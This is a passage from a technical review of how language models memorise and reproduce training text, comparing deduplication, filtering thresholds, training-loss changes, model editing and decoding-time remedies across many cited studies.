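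Their measure of memorisation, which they call contextual memorisation, excludes what a model could have learned from other strings. Like counterfactual memorisation, it relies on a second model trained without the string in question, but it uses the lowest loss which that model reaches at any point in training. The score is

(lowest loss without the string − loss with the string) ÷ lowest loss without the string.

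If the lowest loss on a string is 0.5 without training on it, and training on it reduces the loss to 0.3, the score is 0.4. To avoid training a new model for every string, the researchers usually estimated this lowest loss from unseen strings that are equally common in the language.

An alternative to deduplication measures, after each epoch, what share of the unseen strings has become harder for the model to predict. It then leaves out the same share of the training strings, choosing those with the lowest loss, and brings a string back if the model begins to forget it. Compared with ordinary training, this method reduced contextual memorisation, used fewer training examples, and made the loss on unseen strings more even and often lower on average.

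Ghosh and colleagues found deduplication less effective at both reducing memorisation and improving learning. Deduplication makes every string equally common, but some strings are still easier to memorise than others. The number of epochs probably matters too. Over 50 epochs, the model trains on a string 50 times even if the data contains only one copy of it, unless the developer stops training on that string earlier, as in the alternative method.

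This comparison is less informative about text reuse than about learning, because contextual memorisation excludes text that a model could have predicted anyway. On one of the more repetitive languages, the most and least common tenths of the strings scored nearly the same on this measure. When the researchers instead counted every string with a loss below a fixed threshold, the common strings were more memorised, as in earlier research on repetition. A developer who wants to avoid reproducing training text may care more about the fixed threshold, since a sentence can match a training document whether the model memorised it or worked it out from similar ones.

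## Reuse that remains after similar examples are removed

In the GPT-2 experiment, about one in thirteen top-k outputs still matched the COVID-19 papers after Lee and colleagues had removed similar papers. Some of this reuse probably came from copies that the filter missed, and a better filter could find more. But models can also reproduce passages that appear only once in the data, that are not in the data by the usual definition, or that they learned in pretraining. Filtering the fine-tuning data has less effect on these kinds of reuse, and in some cases none.

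### Copies that the filter misses

Carlini and colleagues provided early evidence in 2022 by testing models that Lee, Ippolito and colleagues had trained on the original and deduplicated versions of C4. They grouped the test passages by how often each occurred in the original C4. The model trained on the original data completed 3.6% of passages that occurred fewer than 35 times, while the model trained without repeated 50-token strings completed 1.2%. Deduplication reduced completions of passages that occurred up to about 100 times, but not of more common ones. Passages that occurred 408 or more times were the easiest to extract.

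Carlini and colleagues suspect that the filters missed some versions of the common passages, because a filter for hundreds of gigabytes has to be efficient and no single definition of a duplicate covers every variant. Even a filter that works equally well on rare and common passages can leave many copies of the common ones. If it misses one copy in ten, two copies remain of a passage that had 20, but 50 remain of a passage that had 500, which may be enough for a model to memorise it.

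Later tests also found that deduplication leaves plenty of repetition. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) found that Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of The Pile memorised only slightly less than those trained on the original. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, sampled 5,000 passages to measure how often text memorised by Pythia models occurs in deduplicated data. Of the passages that the 6.9-billion-parameter model memorised, 94% occurred at least once per 5 million training examples, or roughly 30 times over the full training run.

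Meta's OPT models memorised much less of The Pile than GPT-Neo models did. Their developers deduplicated the training data, which overlaps with The Pile, and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorised a smaller share of The Pile than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful data preparation or differences between the two datasets explained this.

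The copies that remain after filtering are often templates. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, examined a version of C4 from which a near-duplicate filter had removed about 3% of the documents. It still contained many placeholder pages from a website for former school pupils, identical except for the person's name and the school. The pages' similarity scores were close to the filter's threshold, so a slightly lower threshold would have removed more of them. Deleting shared 50-token strings would not have removed the repeated text, because the name or school interrupts it at least every 19 words.

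A fine-tuning collection is small enough to search more thoroughly, checking for shared passages as well as similar documents. Lowering the similarity threshold would also catch more copies, but if it is too low, the filter would delete documents that only share a subject.

Changing the training objective can reduce memorisation even when repeated passages stay in the training data. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open multilingual models, describes inserting passages from Project Gutenberg into the pretraining data up to 128 times each. The developers trained the models with Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss calculation. The models' continuations were no closer to the inserted passages than to unseen passages.

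### Passages with only one copy

Deduplication keeps one copy of each passage, and researchers disagree about whether a model can memorise a passage from a single exposure.

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, concluded that a model can memorize a passage it encounters only once in training. They studied two open models, Pythia 1B and Amber-7B, both trained on deduplicated data. They chose passages that the models had encountered once, early in training, and excluded simple text, meaning any passage that a compression program could shrink by more than a fifth. At several points in training, they gave the model 32 tokens of a passage and counted the token edits needed to turn the model's next 64 tokens into the original text.

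These distances rose and fell with no overall trend. Passages that seemed forgotten came back about as often as others disappeared, although the models were not trained on them again. Some passages needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps. Duan and colleagues call this latent memorisation.

They tested whether the earlier model already contained these passages by adding small random numbers to all its weights. They did this 200 times and kept the continuation closest to the original. This recovered many of the latent passages, but not passages that the model had been trained on without memorising or had not yet been trained on. Sampling 200 continuations at each of four temperatures did not reliably recover the latent passages. A model can therefore retain a passage that doesn't appear in a large sample of its output.

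Huang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that memorisation from one exposure is probably an illusion. They took partly trained Pythia models, inserted new web text into a single batch, and continued training. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced at most about 12 tokens in a row, when each batch held 128 examples. Larger batches led to shorter matches, and Pythia's pretraining used batches of 1,024.

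Huang and colleagues also read the 6% of memorised passages that had seemed rare in their earlier sample:

| Type of passage | Share |
|---|---|
| Templates, usually with the variable details already in the prompt | 54% |
| Variants of other texts, with different spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% |
| Predictable patterns, such as number sequences | 17% |
| Combinations of common phrases | 8% |

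In an example from the Stanford AI Lab's account of the study, Pythia 6.9B was given part of a list of medical abbreviations and correctly continued with the full names of two liver enzymes. That exact continuation occurs once in the training data, but a version of the model saved before training reached that text could already produce it.

The two studies define memorisation and repetition differently. Duan and colleagues count a continuation as memorised even if it has a few errors, whereas Huang and colleagues measure the longest exact match. More importantly, Duan and colleagues count a text as a repeat only if it shares at least 30 tokens in a row with the passage's 64-token continuation. Huang and colleagues also count templates and reworded versions, and ask whether the model could have produced the passage without seeing it.

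One of Duan and colleagues' published examples is a blog disclaimer with a stock sentence saying that readers should verify any product claim with the manufacturer. About 26 tokens of that sentence fall in the continuation, followed by the blog's own name, so the same disclaimer on another blog could fall short of 30 matching tokens and not count as a repeat. The model reproduced most of the stock sentence at all three points shown, then continued with different text. Their other example, an automatic reply from a chat bot, also looks like a template.

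The experiment with random weight changes does not rule out this explanation. Duan and colleagues selected the latent passages because the model later completed them, but did not select the unread passages this way. The latent passages could therefore contain many more templates. A better control would have been unread passages that the model could later complete.

Huang and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they controlled what the model saw, but they tested only 16 passages and models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and they studied only pretraining. Fine-tuning often uses much smaller batches. Lee and colleagues trained their GPT-2 models on one stretch of text per step, so each passage influenced the weights more than it would have in a batch of 128.

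*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why some rare passages persist. It compares rare memorised passages, which occur up to five times in Pythia's training data, with more common ones. The paper measures how closely the weight changes from training on a passage align with the changes that would improve the model's prediction of it. In the 1-billion-parameter model, this alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for common memorised passages, about 0.25 for rare ones, and about 0.18 for passages the model had not memorised.

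They also measured the effect of the rest of the training data. It tended to weaken the model's memorization of the common passages, so the model needed repeated exposure to keep them. On average, it had almost no effect on the rare ones. If this is right, deduplication works on common passages by removing the repetition they need, but it can't work this way on a rare passage that persists without repetition. The evidence is limited because each group had only 32 passages and the researchers simulated training steps at saved checkpoints instead of following the original run. A passage that occurs five times is also still repeated, and a low count can leave out variants, as Huang and colleagues found.

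### Counterfactual memorisation after deduplication

Zhang and colleagues define the counterfactual memorisation of a document *x* as

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x,

where accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's first choice is correct. They trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of some 2 million documents, and repeated this for three collections. They could then calculate the score for any document by dividing the same 400 models into those that had trained on it and those that had not.

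In a collection of news articles, training on an old report printed entirely in capitals raised accuracy by 65 percentage points, giving it a score of 0.65. A templated article about stock options scored only 0.04, because models trained without it had trained on others like it. Suppose a passage has ten copies and each model trains on a random quarter of the data. Of the models whose training data excludes one particular copy, only 0.75⁹, or about 7.5%, also exclude the other nine. Almost every model therefore learns the passage, and the score for any one copy is low.

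Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in the distribution of memorisation scores between the original C4 and the deduplicated version. The most highly memorised documents were mostly unaffected. This is partly because the filter removed only 3% of the documents, but a more thorough filter might not have lowered the scores either, since high-scoring documents usually have no near-duplicates to remove. If a filter reduces ten copies to one, the score of the remaining copy could even rise, because models trained without it no longer learn the passage from the other copies.

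The result concerns the rare text that deduplication leaves behind, so it doesn't contradict the finding that deduplication reduces copying. Although this text was rare in the dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on it repeatedly, over 60 epochs. Memorisation rose steadily with the number of epochs.

Fine-tuning for several epochs can also lead a model to memorise a record that appears only once in the data. In Bossy and colleagues' experiment, full fine-tuning led the model to memorise about 4% of the tested patient records that had only one copy. Lowering the similarity threshold would not help with such records, because there are no similar records to remove. Filtering the pretraining data would not help either if the record occurs only in the fine-tuning data. The developer would have to delete the record, remove its sensitive details, or train on it fewer times.

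### Text that is not in the data

A model can complete a passage even when a search of its training data does not find it. In retraining experiments by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, models still completed up to 40% of the sequences deleted from their training data. The researchers used 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text and deleted 151,598 different sequences for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. The share of deleted sequences that models still completed was fairly stable from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

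In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with an OLMo 2 model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences, although it had never seen them verbatim. They ran this experiment and nine others in a single training run and found little interaction between them. The share may be higher than the earlier experiment's 40% partly because they trained on 210 billion tokens, about six times as many, and a larger collection is likely to contain more near-copies of any given passage.

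Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that such passages should be treated, for practical purposes, as part of the training data rather than absent from it, because a model trained on a near-duplicate has been exposed to the content. On this view, most of the surviving completions are ordinary memorisation that an exact filter failed to prevent. The strictest filter that Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tried, which looked for a run of five shared tokens, reduced the surviving completions to about 1%. But it would be a drastic rule for a fine-tuning collection, since almost any two patent claims share such a run.

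Some of the remaining 1% is text that a model can predict without having memorised it. To measure how much, Cooper and colleagues compare a model's success on training passages with its success on similar passages that it cannot have seen. They asked the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to produce the last 10 tokens of passages from Wikipedia articles. It succeeded on 7.54% of the training passages and on about 1.8% of passages from articles written after training, so around 24% of the apparent memorisation was prediction. No data filter can prevent such matches, and there is little reason to try to prevent them.

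People can also deliberately hide text from a filter. In a second set of experiments, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues chose three recent texts, including an extract from a *New York Times* article, that were very unlikely to be in the models' earlier training data. They altered each text in many ways, so that no altered version shared a long run of tokens with the original, and fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters on these versions. They counted a completion as successful if it was more than 90% similar to the original.

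Replacing tokens with random ones was especially effective. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters completed one of the texts after training on versions in which about half the tokens were random, and larger models generally did better. Randomly changing the case of letters also worked in many settings. Cutting the text into short pieces surrounded by random tokens mostly failed.

A similarity filter would probably not remove the versions with random tokens. If each version keeps a random half of the original, any two versions share only about a quarter of it, so their tf-idf cosine would be around 0.25 if all tokens had equal weight. But together the versions contain every token of the text many times. Shilov and colleagues estimate that a variant with half its tokens replaced has 0.13 to 0.19 times the effect of an exact copy. If these effects add up, 1,000 such variants have the effect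 of 130 to 190 exact copies.

This mainly matters to developers who accept data from people who might plant text in it. Ordinary documents don't have random tokens in every sentence, and a check for garbled text would find these versions more easily than a lower similarity threshold would. Lowercasing all text before comparing documents would remove the changes in case.

### Text learned in pretraining

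Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text that is not in the fine-tuning data. The strongest evidence comes from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, in which Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on novels, then tested them on 81 other books. For some books, the models' output over many attempts covered 85 to 90% of the text. The longest unbroken copied passages were more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's output covered about 7% of the text on average, and no copied passage was longer than 26 words.

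Coverage exaggerates how much of a book a reader would recognise as copied, because it counts every match of at least five words. When the researchers fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 77% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 6% in matches of 50 words or more. For some famous books, though, long matches alone covered much of the text. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in passages of at least 50 words.

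Results for Llama 3.1 405B suggest that the model already contained the text before fine-tuning. Meta has released a pretrained version of this model and a version further trained to follow instructions. The pretrained version's output covered as much as 92% of a book. The instruction-trained version's output covered 10 to 25%, and fine-tuning that version on novels raised coverage to between 50 and 80%. Instruction training had therefore made the model much less likely to reproduce the books but had not erased them.

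Cooper and colleagues show that a model can retain text without reproducing it. For Llama 3.1 70B, they found that a probability of just 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token continuation can be enough to show that the model memorised a book passage, because similar unseen text is even less likely. Sampling would almost never produce that passage, but fine-tuning could make such passages more likely, even if a test beforehand found no copying.

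Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues got similar results after fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels, but very little copying after fine-tuning on synthetic stories. They attribute the difference to Woolf's novels almost certainly being in the pretraining data. This explanation is reasonable, but the synthetic stories were also written in a different style, and the comparison used only one test book, *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning a model on new literary fiction that it could not have seen would help separate the effect of familiarity from that of style.

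These results differ greatly from those for GPT-2, where fine-tuning almost ended exact copying from the pretraining data. The newer models are much larger, and larger models generally memorise more. Fine-tuning on patent claims and medical papers also moved GPT-2 away from much of the web text it had learned, whereas fine-tuning on novels moved the newer models closer to the books they had memorised.

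Removing similar novels from the fine-tuning data would not solve this problem, because the copied books were never in that data. Removing text that the model already predicts well, as the perplexity filter for GPT-2 was meant to do, might help, but nobody has shown that it works for books in models of this size. It would also leave fewer good examples for a developer who wants a model to write literary fiction.

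Filtering the pretraining data deals with the cause more directly. Books with more Goodreads ratings tended to be copied more (rank correlation 0.70), so repetition across the web probably contributes to the copying. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues searched two large web collections for the longest passages that the models had reproduced. Only about 10% of those longer than 150 words had an exact match, but about 87% had a match when the researchers ignored case and punctuation. A filter would need to ignore them too to find the repeated extracts.

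Even a thorough filter might leave one complete copy of each book. Of the 81 test books, 80 are in at least one of two pirated collections, and the researchers suspect that the models trained on complete copies. Leaving out both a book and long extracts from it would be the surest way to prevent a model from memorising its wording. Only whoever pretrains the model can do this, and most developers who fine-tune use a model that another company trained.

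## What removal costs and how other remedies compare

Lowering a filter's similarity threshold removes more copies, but it also deletes documents whose small differences matter. Few fine-tuning studies have measured how much this lowers performance. Other remedies change the training process, the finished model or the way it generates text, and they also have drawbacks.

### What a lower threshold deletes

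Sometimes the model is supposed to learn the small differences between documents. In *Git History Is a Pangenome*, Chopra (2026) studied 306 public software repositories and found that about nine in ten tokens of an edited file already existed before the edit. A file with a bug and its corrected version are therefore near-duplicates, but a model learning to fix bugs needs both. For such data, Chopra advises against removing the intermediate versions.

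Exercises that follow a template raise the same problem. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on worked solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 14.7% to 41.7%. Training on varied maths problems instead raised it to 66.0%, but this fell to 17.0% when the researchers removed the long reasoning from the solutions and left only the final explanations and answers. Countdown puzzles differ mainly in their numbers, so a filter that compares prompts could delete most of them, along with the reasoning in their solutions.

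A filter can also delete a correction and keep the document it corrects. Chopra took the deduplication script used for The Stack, a large collection of code, and ran it on every version of every file. The script keeps the first file it reads from each group of similar files. With the versions in arbitrary order, it kept the current version of only 40 to 52% of files. Sorting the versions from newest to oldest raised this to 94% with almost no overhead. Chopra didn't train any models, so the effect on the code that models write is unknown. The same sorting should work for corrected papers or updated medical guidelines if the developer has their dates.

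Filtering can also leave too few examples of rare subjects. If a collection has only five reports on a rare disease and all five follow the same form, a low threshold might leave just one. This risk is less obvious because a filter deletes most from the subjects with the most repetition, which can increase a rare subject's share of the data. Evidence on this kind of loss is scarce and comes from images. *FairDeDup* (2024) modifies SemDeDup so that, when choosing which image in a group to keep, it favours types of people underrepresented among the images kept so far.

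If the examples have labels, a developer can use the labels to avoid removing similar examples that differ in important ways. Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model selection meets clinical semantics*, fine-tuned models to assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. They treated two summaries as duplicates only if their embeddings had a similarity above 0.9 and their codes were identical. A summary that matches another almost word for word but has one additional diagnosis code therefore stays in the data.

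### Measured effects on performance

The closest test to fine-tuning on plain documents comes from *Primus* (2025), a set of cybersecurity datasets. Its developers deduplicated 1.21 billion tokens of web text, which left 0.23 billion. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the deduplicated text for two epochs, and another copy on an equally large sample of the original text. The model trained on deduplicated text did significantly better on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, so a fixed amount of training was more useful on varied text. The comparison didn't include a model trained on all 1.21 billion tokens, so it doesn't show whether the deleted text contained anything useful.

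Pretraining results suggest that a filter's effect on model performance depends on whether it deletes whole documents or only repeated strings. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared methods on educational web pages by average score across eight benchmarks. Removing whole documents with MinHash lowered the average from 51.89 to 51.51, while deleting repeated strings with a suffix array raised it to 52.79. These differences are small, but they favour the method that can also remove passages such as the BMJ licence notice.

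Removing more data does not always help. *ManufactuBERT* reports that a more aggressive method than SemDeDup brought no further improvement on a manufacturing benchmark. *FineWeb2* found that deduplication generally improved models, but the size of the effect varied greatly between languages and had no clear relationship to how much data a language had. A removal threshold that works for one collection may therefore be harmful for another.

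### Repetition in reasoning fine-tuning

Repeating data in pretraining can make a model perform worse. Chopra cites an experiment in which repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform like one with 400 million. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) criticises that experiment for training every model on the same number of tokens, which left the larger ones undertrained, but it also treats exact repeats as harmful.

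Fine-tuning on long worked solutions appears to be different. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained every model for 51,200 steps, with one example per step, and varied the number of different examples. The table shows average accuracy on two AIME competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. The last column is the share of training tokens for which Olmo 3's top prediction was correct.

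| Epochs | Different examples | Accuracy, Olmo 3 7B | Accuracy, Qwen3 4B | Training tokens predicted, Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 12.4% | 100% |

Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for a single epoch, so the settings did not favour repetition. Part of the gain came from learning to finish answers, since an unfinished solution has no final answer to mark. Olmo 3 finished only 24% of its answers within the length limit after one epoch, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. The smaller Qwen3 model did best at eight epochs and then got worse.

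Ren and colleagues found that variety in the training examples still helps. They trained three models for 640 steps each and tested them on the 2024 AIME. The model trained on one pass through about 20,000 examples scored 48.0%, and the one trained on eight passes through 2,500 examples scored 61.7%. The third, trained on eight passes through all 20,000 examples in larger batches, scored 66.0%.

These results don't justify leaving near-duplicates in the data, because extra epochs repeat every example equally, while near-duplicates repeat only some texts. A developer could remove the near-duplicates and then train for several epochs on what remains. But Olmo 3's accuracy levelled off only when it could predict nearly all of its training tokens, and after that many exposures, removing a few copies may do little to prevent memorisation. Neither study measured reuse in ordinary output. Copying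 matters less when the solutions come from another model, as they did here, than when the data contains patient records or novels.

### Lower scores without lower ability

Removing semantic duplicates can lower a model's benchmark scores without making it less able, if some of the deleted examples were versions of the test questions. Researchers call this overlap soft contamination. In 2026 they searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 and found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for about 76% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming contest site.

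They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test based on short stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half, and by just as much on the other half, which had no rewritten versions in the data. On True Detective, a similar benchmark, accuracy stayed between 28 and 30%. The model had learned to answer MuSR's type of question without becoming noticeably better at related problems.

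Even when rewritten questions made up only 5% of 10,000 fine-tuning examples, the model scored 16.9 percentage points higher on those questions than a model trained on clean data, and 11.4 points higher on the other half of the test. Removing the rewritten questions would erase these gains, and a developer who looked only at MuSR scores might conclude that the filter had damaged the model.

The pattern was less clear on other tests. Fine-tuning on rewritten MBPP exercises also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, so those examples seem to have taught a more general skill. Fine-tuning on rewritten ZebraLogic logic puzzles hardly helped, and one set lowered accuracy from 37% to 28%. A developer who sees a score fall after removal should therefore check a related benchmark before concluding that the filter harmed the model. Ordinary deduplication keeps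 one example from each group of similar ones, and that example may still match a test question, so a full correction also requires comparing the training data with the test questions.

### Changes to training

In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) tested remedies that leave the training data unchanged. They fine-tuned models on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs. After each epoch, they gave the model 12, 16 or 20 tokens of a training example and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 20 exactly. Memorisation rose sharply in the first few epochs, often before the model reached its best results on unseen data, so the usual practice of stopping training at that point can come too late.

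One alternative is to stop training when the average score for partial copying exceeds 20%. The score measures how many runs of four, five and six tokens from the correct continuation also appear in the model's output, in any order. Examples that the model memorised usually had higher scores than others one epoch earlier.

They also built the idea into the loss by adding a term that penalises the model when its confidence in an n-gram exceeds the original model's by more than a set margin. This takes extra computation because the original model must run alongside the one in training. For comparison, they tested Goldfish loss, the method used for *Apertus*.

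| Method | Examples memorised | Task performance below the best result |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 18.4% | – |
| Early stopping on the n-gram score | 8.3% | 7.8 points |
| N-gram-aware loss | 5.4% | 5.0 points |
| Goldfish loss | 6.0% | 5.2 points |

These are averages over six models with 2.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. The n-gram-aware loss reduced memorisation by 70% compared with no remedy and by 34% compared with early stopping. The paper's headline figure of up to 40% is also a comparison with early stopping.

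The test counts only exact completions. A model penalized for confidence in particular strings might reproduce the same content in other words. Slack and Al Moubayed did not check for this.

### Changes to the trained model

A developer who discovers copying after training can try to suppress particular passages. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this by changing individual neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, called its output vector, to the model's calculation, scaled by how active the neuron is. The vector makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. The method finds neurons that promote a token in the copied passage and alters their vectors so that they promote it less.

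The researchers tested the new editing method on 634 passages that OLMo-7B had reproduced almost exactly when given the preceding text. They edited the model for one passage at a time and restored the original weights before the next. After up to five vector changes per passage, 24% of the passages still appeared in at least one of 21 attempts with different decoding methods. With up to 20 changes, the figure fell to 2%. It was 32% for REVS, an earlier editing method.

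Stronger suppression did more damage to the original model's correct predictions of the same tokens in other contexts. Five changes damaged 19% of these predictions and 20 changes damaged 53%, compared with 4% for REVS. Damage also accumulated across edits. Suppressing 100 passages in one model, with up to five changes each, raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 16.6 to about 69 on average and lowered its accuracy on factual questions by 15 points. The damage depended heavily on the order of the edits. REVS raised perplexity by only 2.1 but left 26% of the passages recoverable, compared with 4% for the new method. On three other models, REVS suppressed more passages than the new method, so neither is clearly better.

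Editing works only on passages that the developer already knows about. In *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026) take a more general approach. They add a layer just before the model chooses its next token and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The layer learns to pass on less information, which they hope will remove exact wording but preserve general meaning.

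One study tested a new kind of added layer by taking overlapping 100-token windows from books and counting those whose ending the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing from the beginning. With the new layer, Llama 3.1 8B's count fell from 1,506 to 106 for *Animal Farm*, but only from 1,432 to 957 for *Crime and Punishment*. An ordinary added layer trained on the same data reduced the *Animal Farm* count to 502. Much of that drop therefore came from adding and training a layer of any kind. The new layer made generation 9 to 10% slower. It hardly changed Qwen3 8B's benchmark scores, but lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 64.0 to 59.8.

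### Changes to generation

An early attempt to discourage copying while the model writes was *FOCUS* (Lan, Fang and colleagues, 2024). The method runs the model normally and also with prompts saying that the following text contains exact copies, reworded passages or borrowed ideas. If a token is more likely with a copying prompt, the method reduces its probability. For each token, it calculates

*d* = normal probability − probability with the copying prompt,

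using the prompt that gives the lowest *d*. If *d* is negative, it multiplies the normal probability by e^(λ*d*), where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with normal probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a copying prompt changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. With λ = 5, the first token's probability drops from 0.6 to 0.36.

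Lan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on sentences from research papers and checked the output with Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector. The share of matching text fell from 12% to 4% for LLaMA 2, from 5% to 2% for the large version of GPT-2, and from 6% to 3% for T5. Two volunteers rated coherence and fluency about the same as before in most cases, although coherence fell from 92.3% to 87.5% for LLaMA 2 on short stories. The method assumes that a model can distinguish copied continuations from original ones. The researchers found that a prompt to copy increased overlap with the training data, which gives this assumption some support.

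Output filters are simpler. Hakimi and colleagues describe MemFree, a 2023 method that stops a model from producing n-grams that occur in its training data. Such a filter needs a searchable index of the protected text. It also misses reworded content, which made up more than 90% of the COVID-19 model's matches with its fine-tuning data. Even a changed comma or capital letter can let copied text through. Blocking shorter strings would catch more rewording but would also block ordinary phrases.

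### Comparing and combining the remedies

| Remedy | What the developer needs | What the researchers measured | Reported reduction | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing similar papers, GPT-2 | Fine-tuning data | Verbatim, paraphrase and idea reuse in ordinary output | 24% | Not measured |
| Early stopping on the n-gram score | Training run and data | Exact completion of 20 tokens | 55% | 7.8 points on tasks |
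| N-gram-aware loss | Training run and original model | Exact completion of 20 tokens | 70% | 5.0 points on tasks, extra computation |
| *FOCUS* | Token probabilities during generation | Text matched by Turnitin | 50–67% | Coherence from 4.8 points lower to 5 higher |
| Output vector editing, five changes | Weights and known passages | Near-exact completion of 20 tokens | 76% | Damage to 19% of related predictions |
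| Added bottleneck layer, Llama 3.1 8B | Weights and some training | Chance of exact completion | 26–97%, depending on the book | Up to 4.2 points on benchmarks, 10% slower |
| Exact-match filter | Output and an index of protected text | – | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |

The percentages come from different models and measures, so they cannot be used to rank the remedies. The editing study, for example, tested only passages that the model already reproduced, so its starting rate was 100%. The GPT-2 study counted reuse in ordinary output, where most documents had no match to begin with.

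The studies also measure different kinds of reuse, and only the GPT-2 study counted paraphrase and idea reuse separately. Some remedies could turn exact copies into paraphrases, which their own tests would record as a success. ParaPO, a method that Hakimi and colleagues mention, deliberately trains a model to prefer paraphrases to exact copies. Paraphrasing may help with a licence notice, but it doesn't protect a patient's details.

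A developer can combine removal with any of these remedies, or with low-rank LoRA, because removal happens before training starts. None of the studies of the other remedies tested such a combination. Joshi and Smith compared deduplication and masking on Enron emails, but as alternatives rather than together. Removal and early stopping might work well together, since a model trained on fewer copies should take longer to reach the stopping score and could learn more before then. The benefits of removal and an n-gram-aware loss probably overlap, because both act on text that the model would otherwise see too often or learn too well. Testing for this overlap would require training four models (one with removal, one with the loss, one with both and one with neither) and counting paraphrases as well as exact copies.
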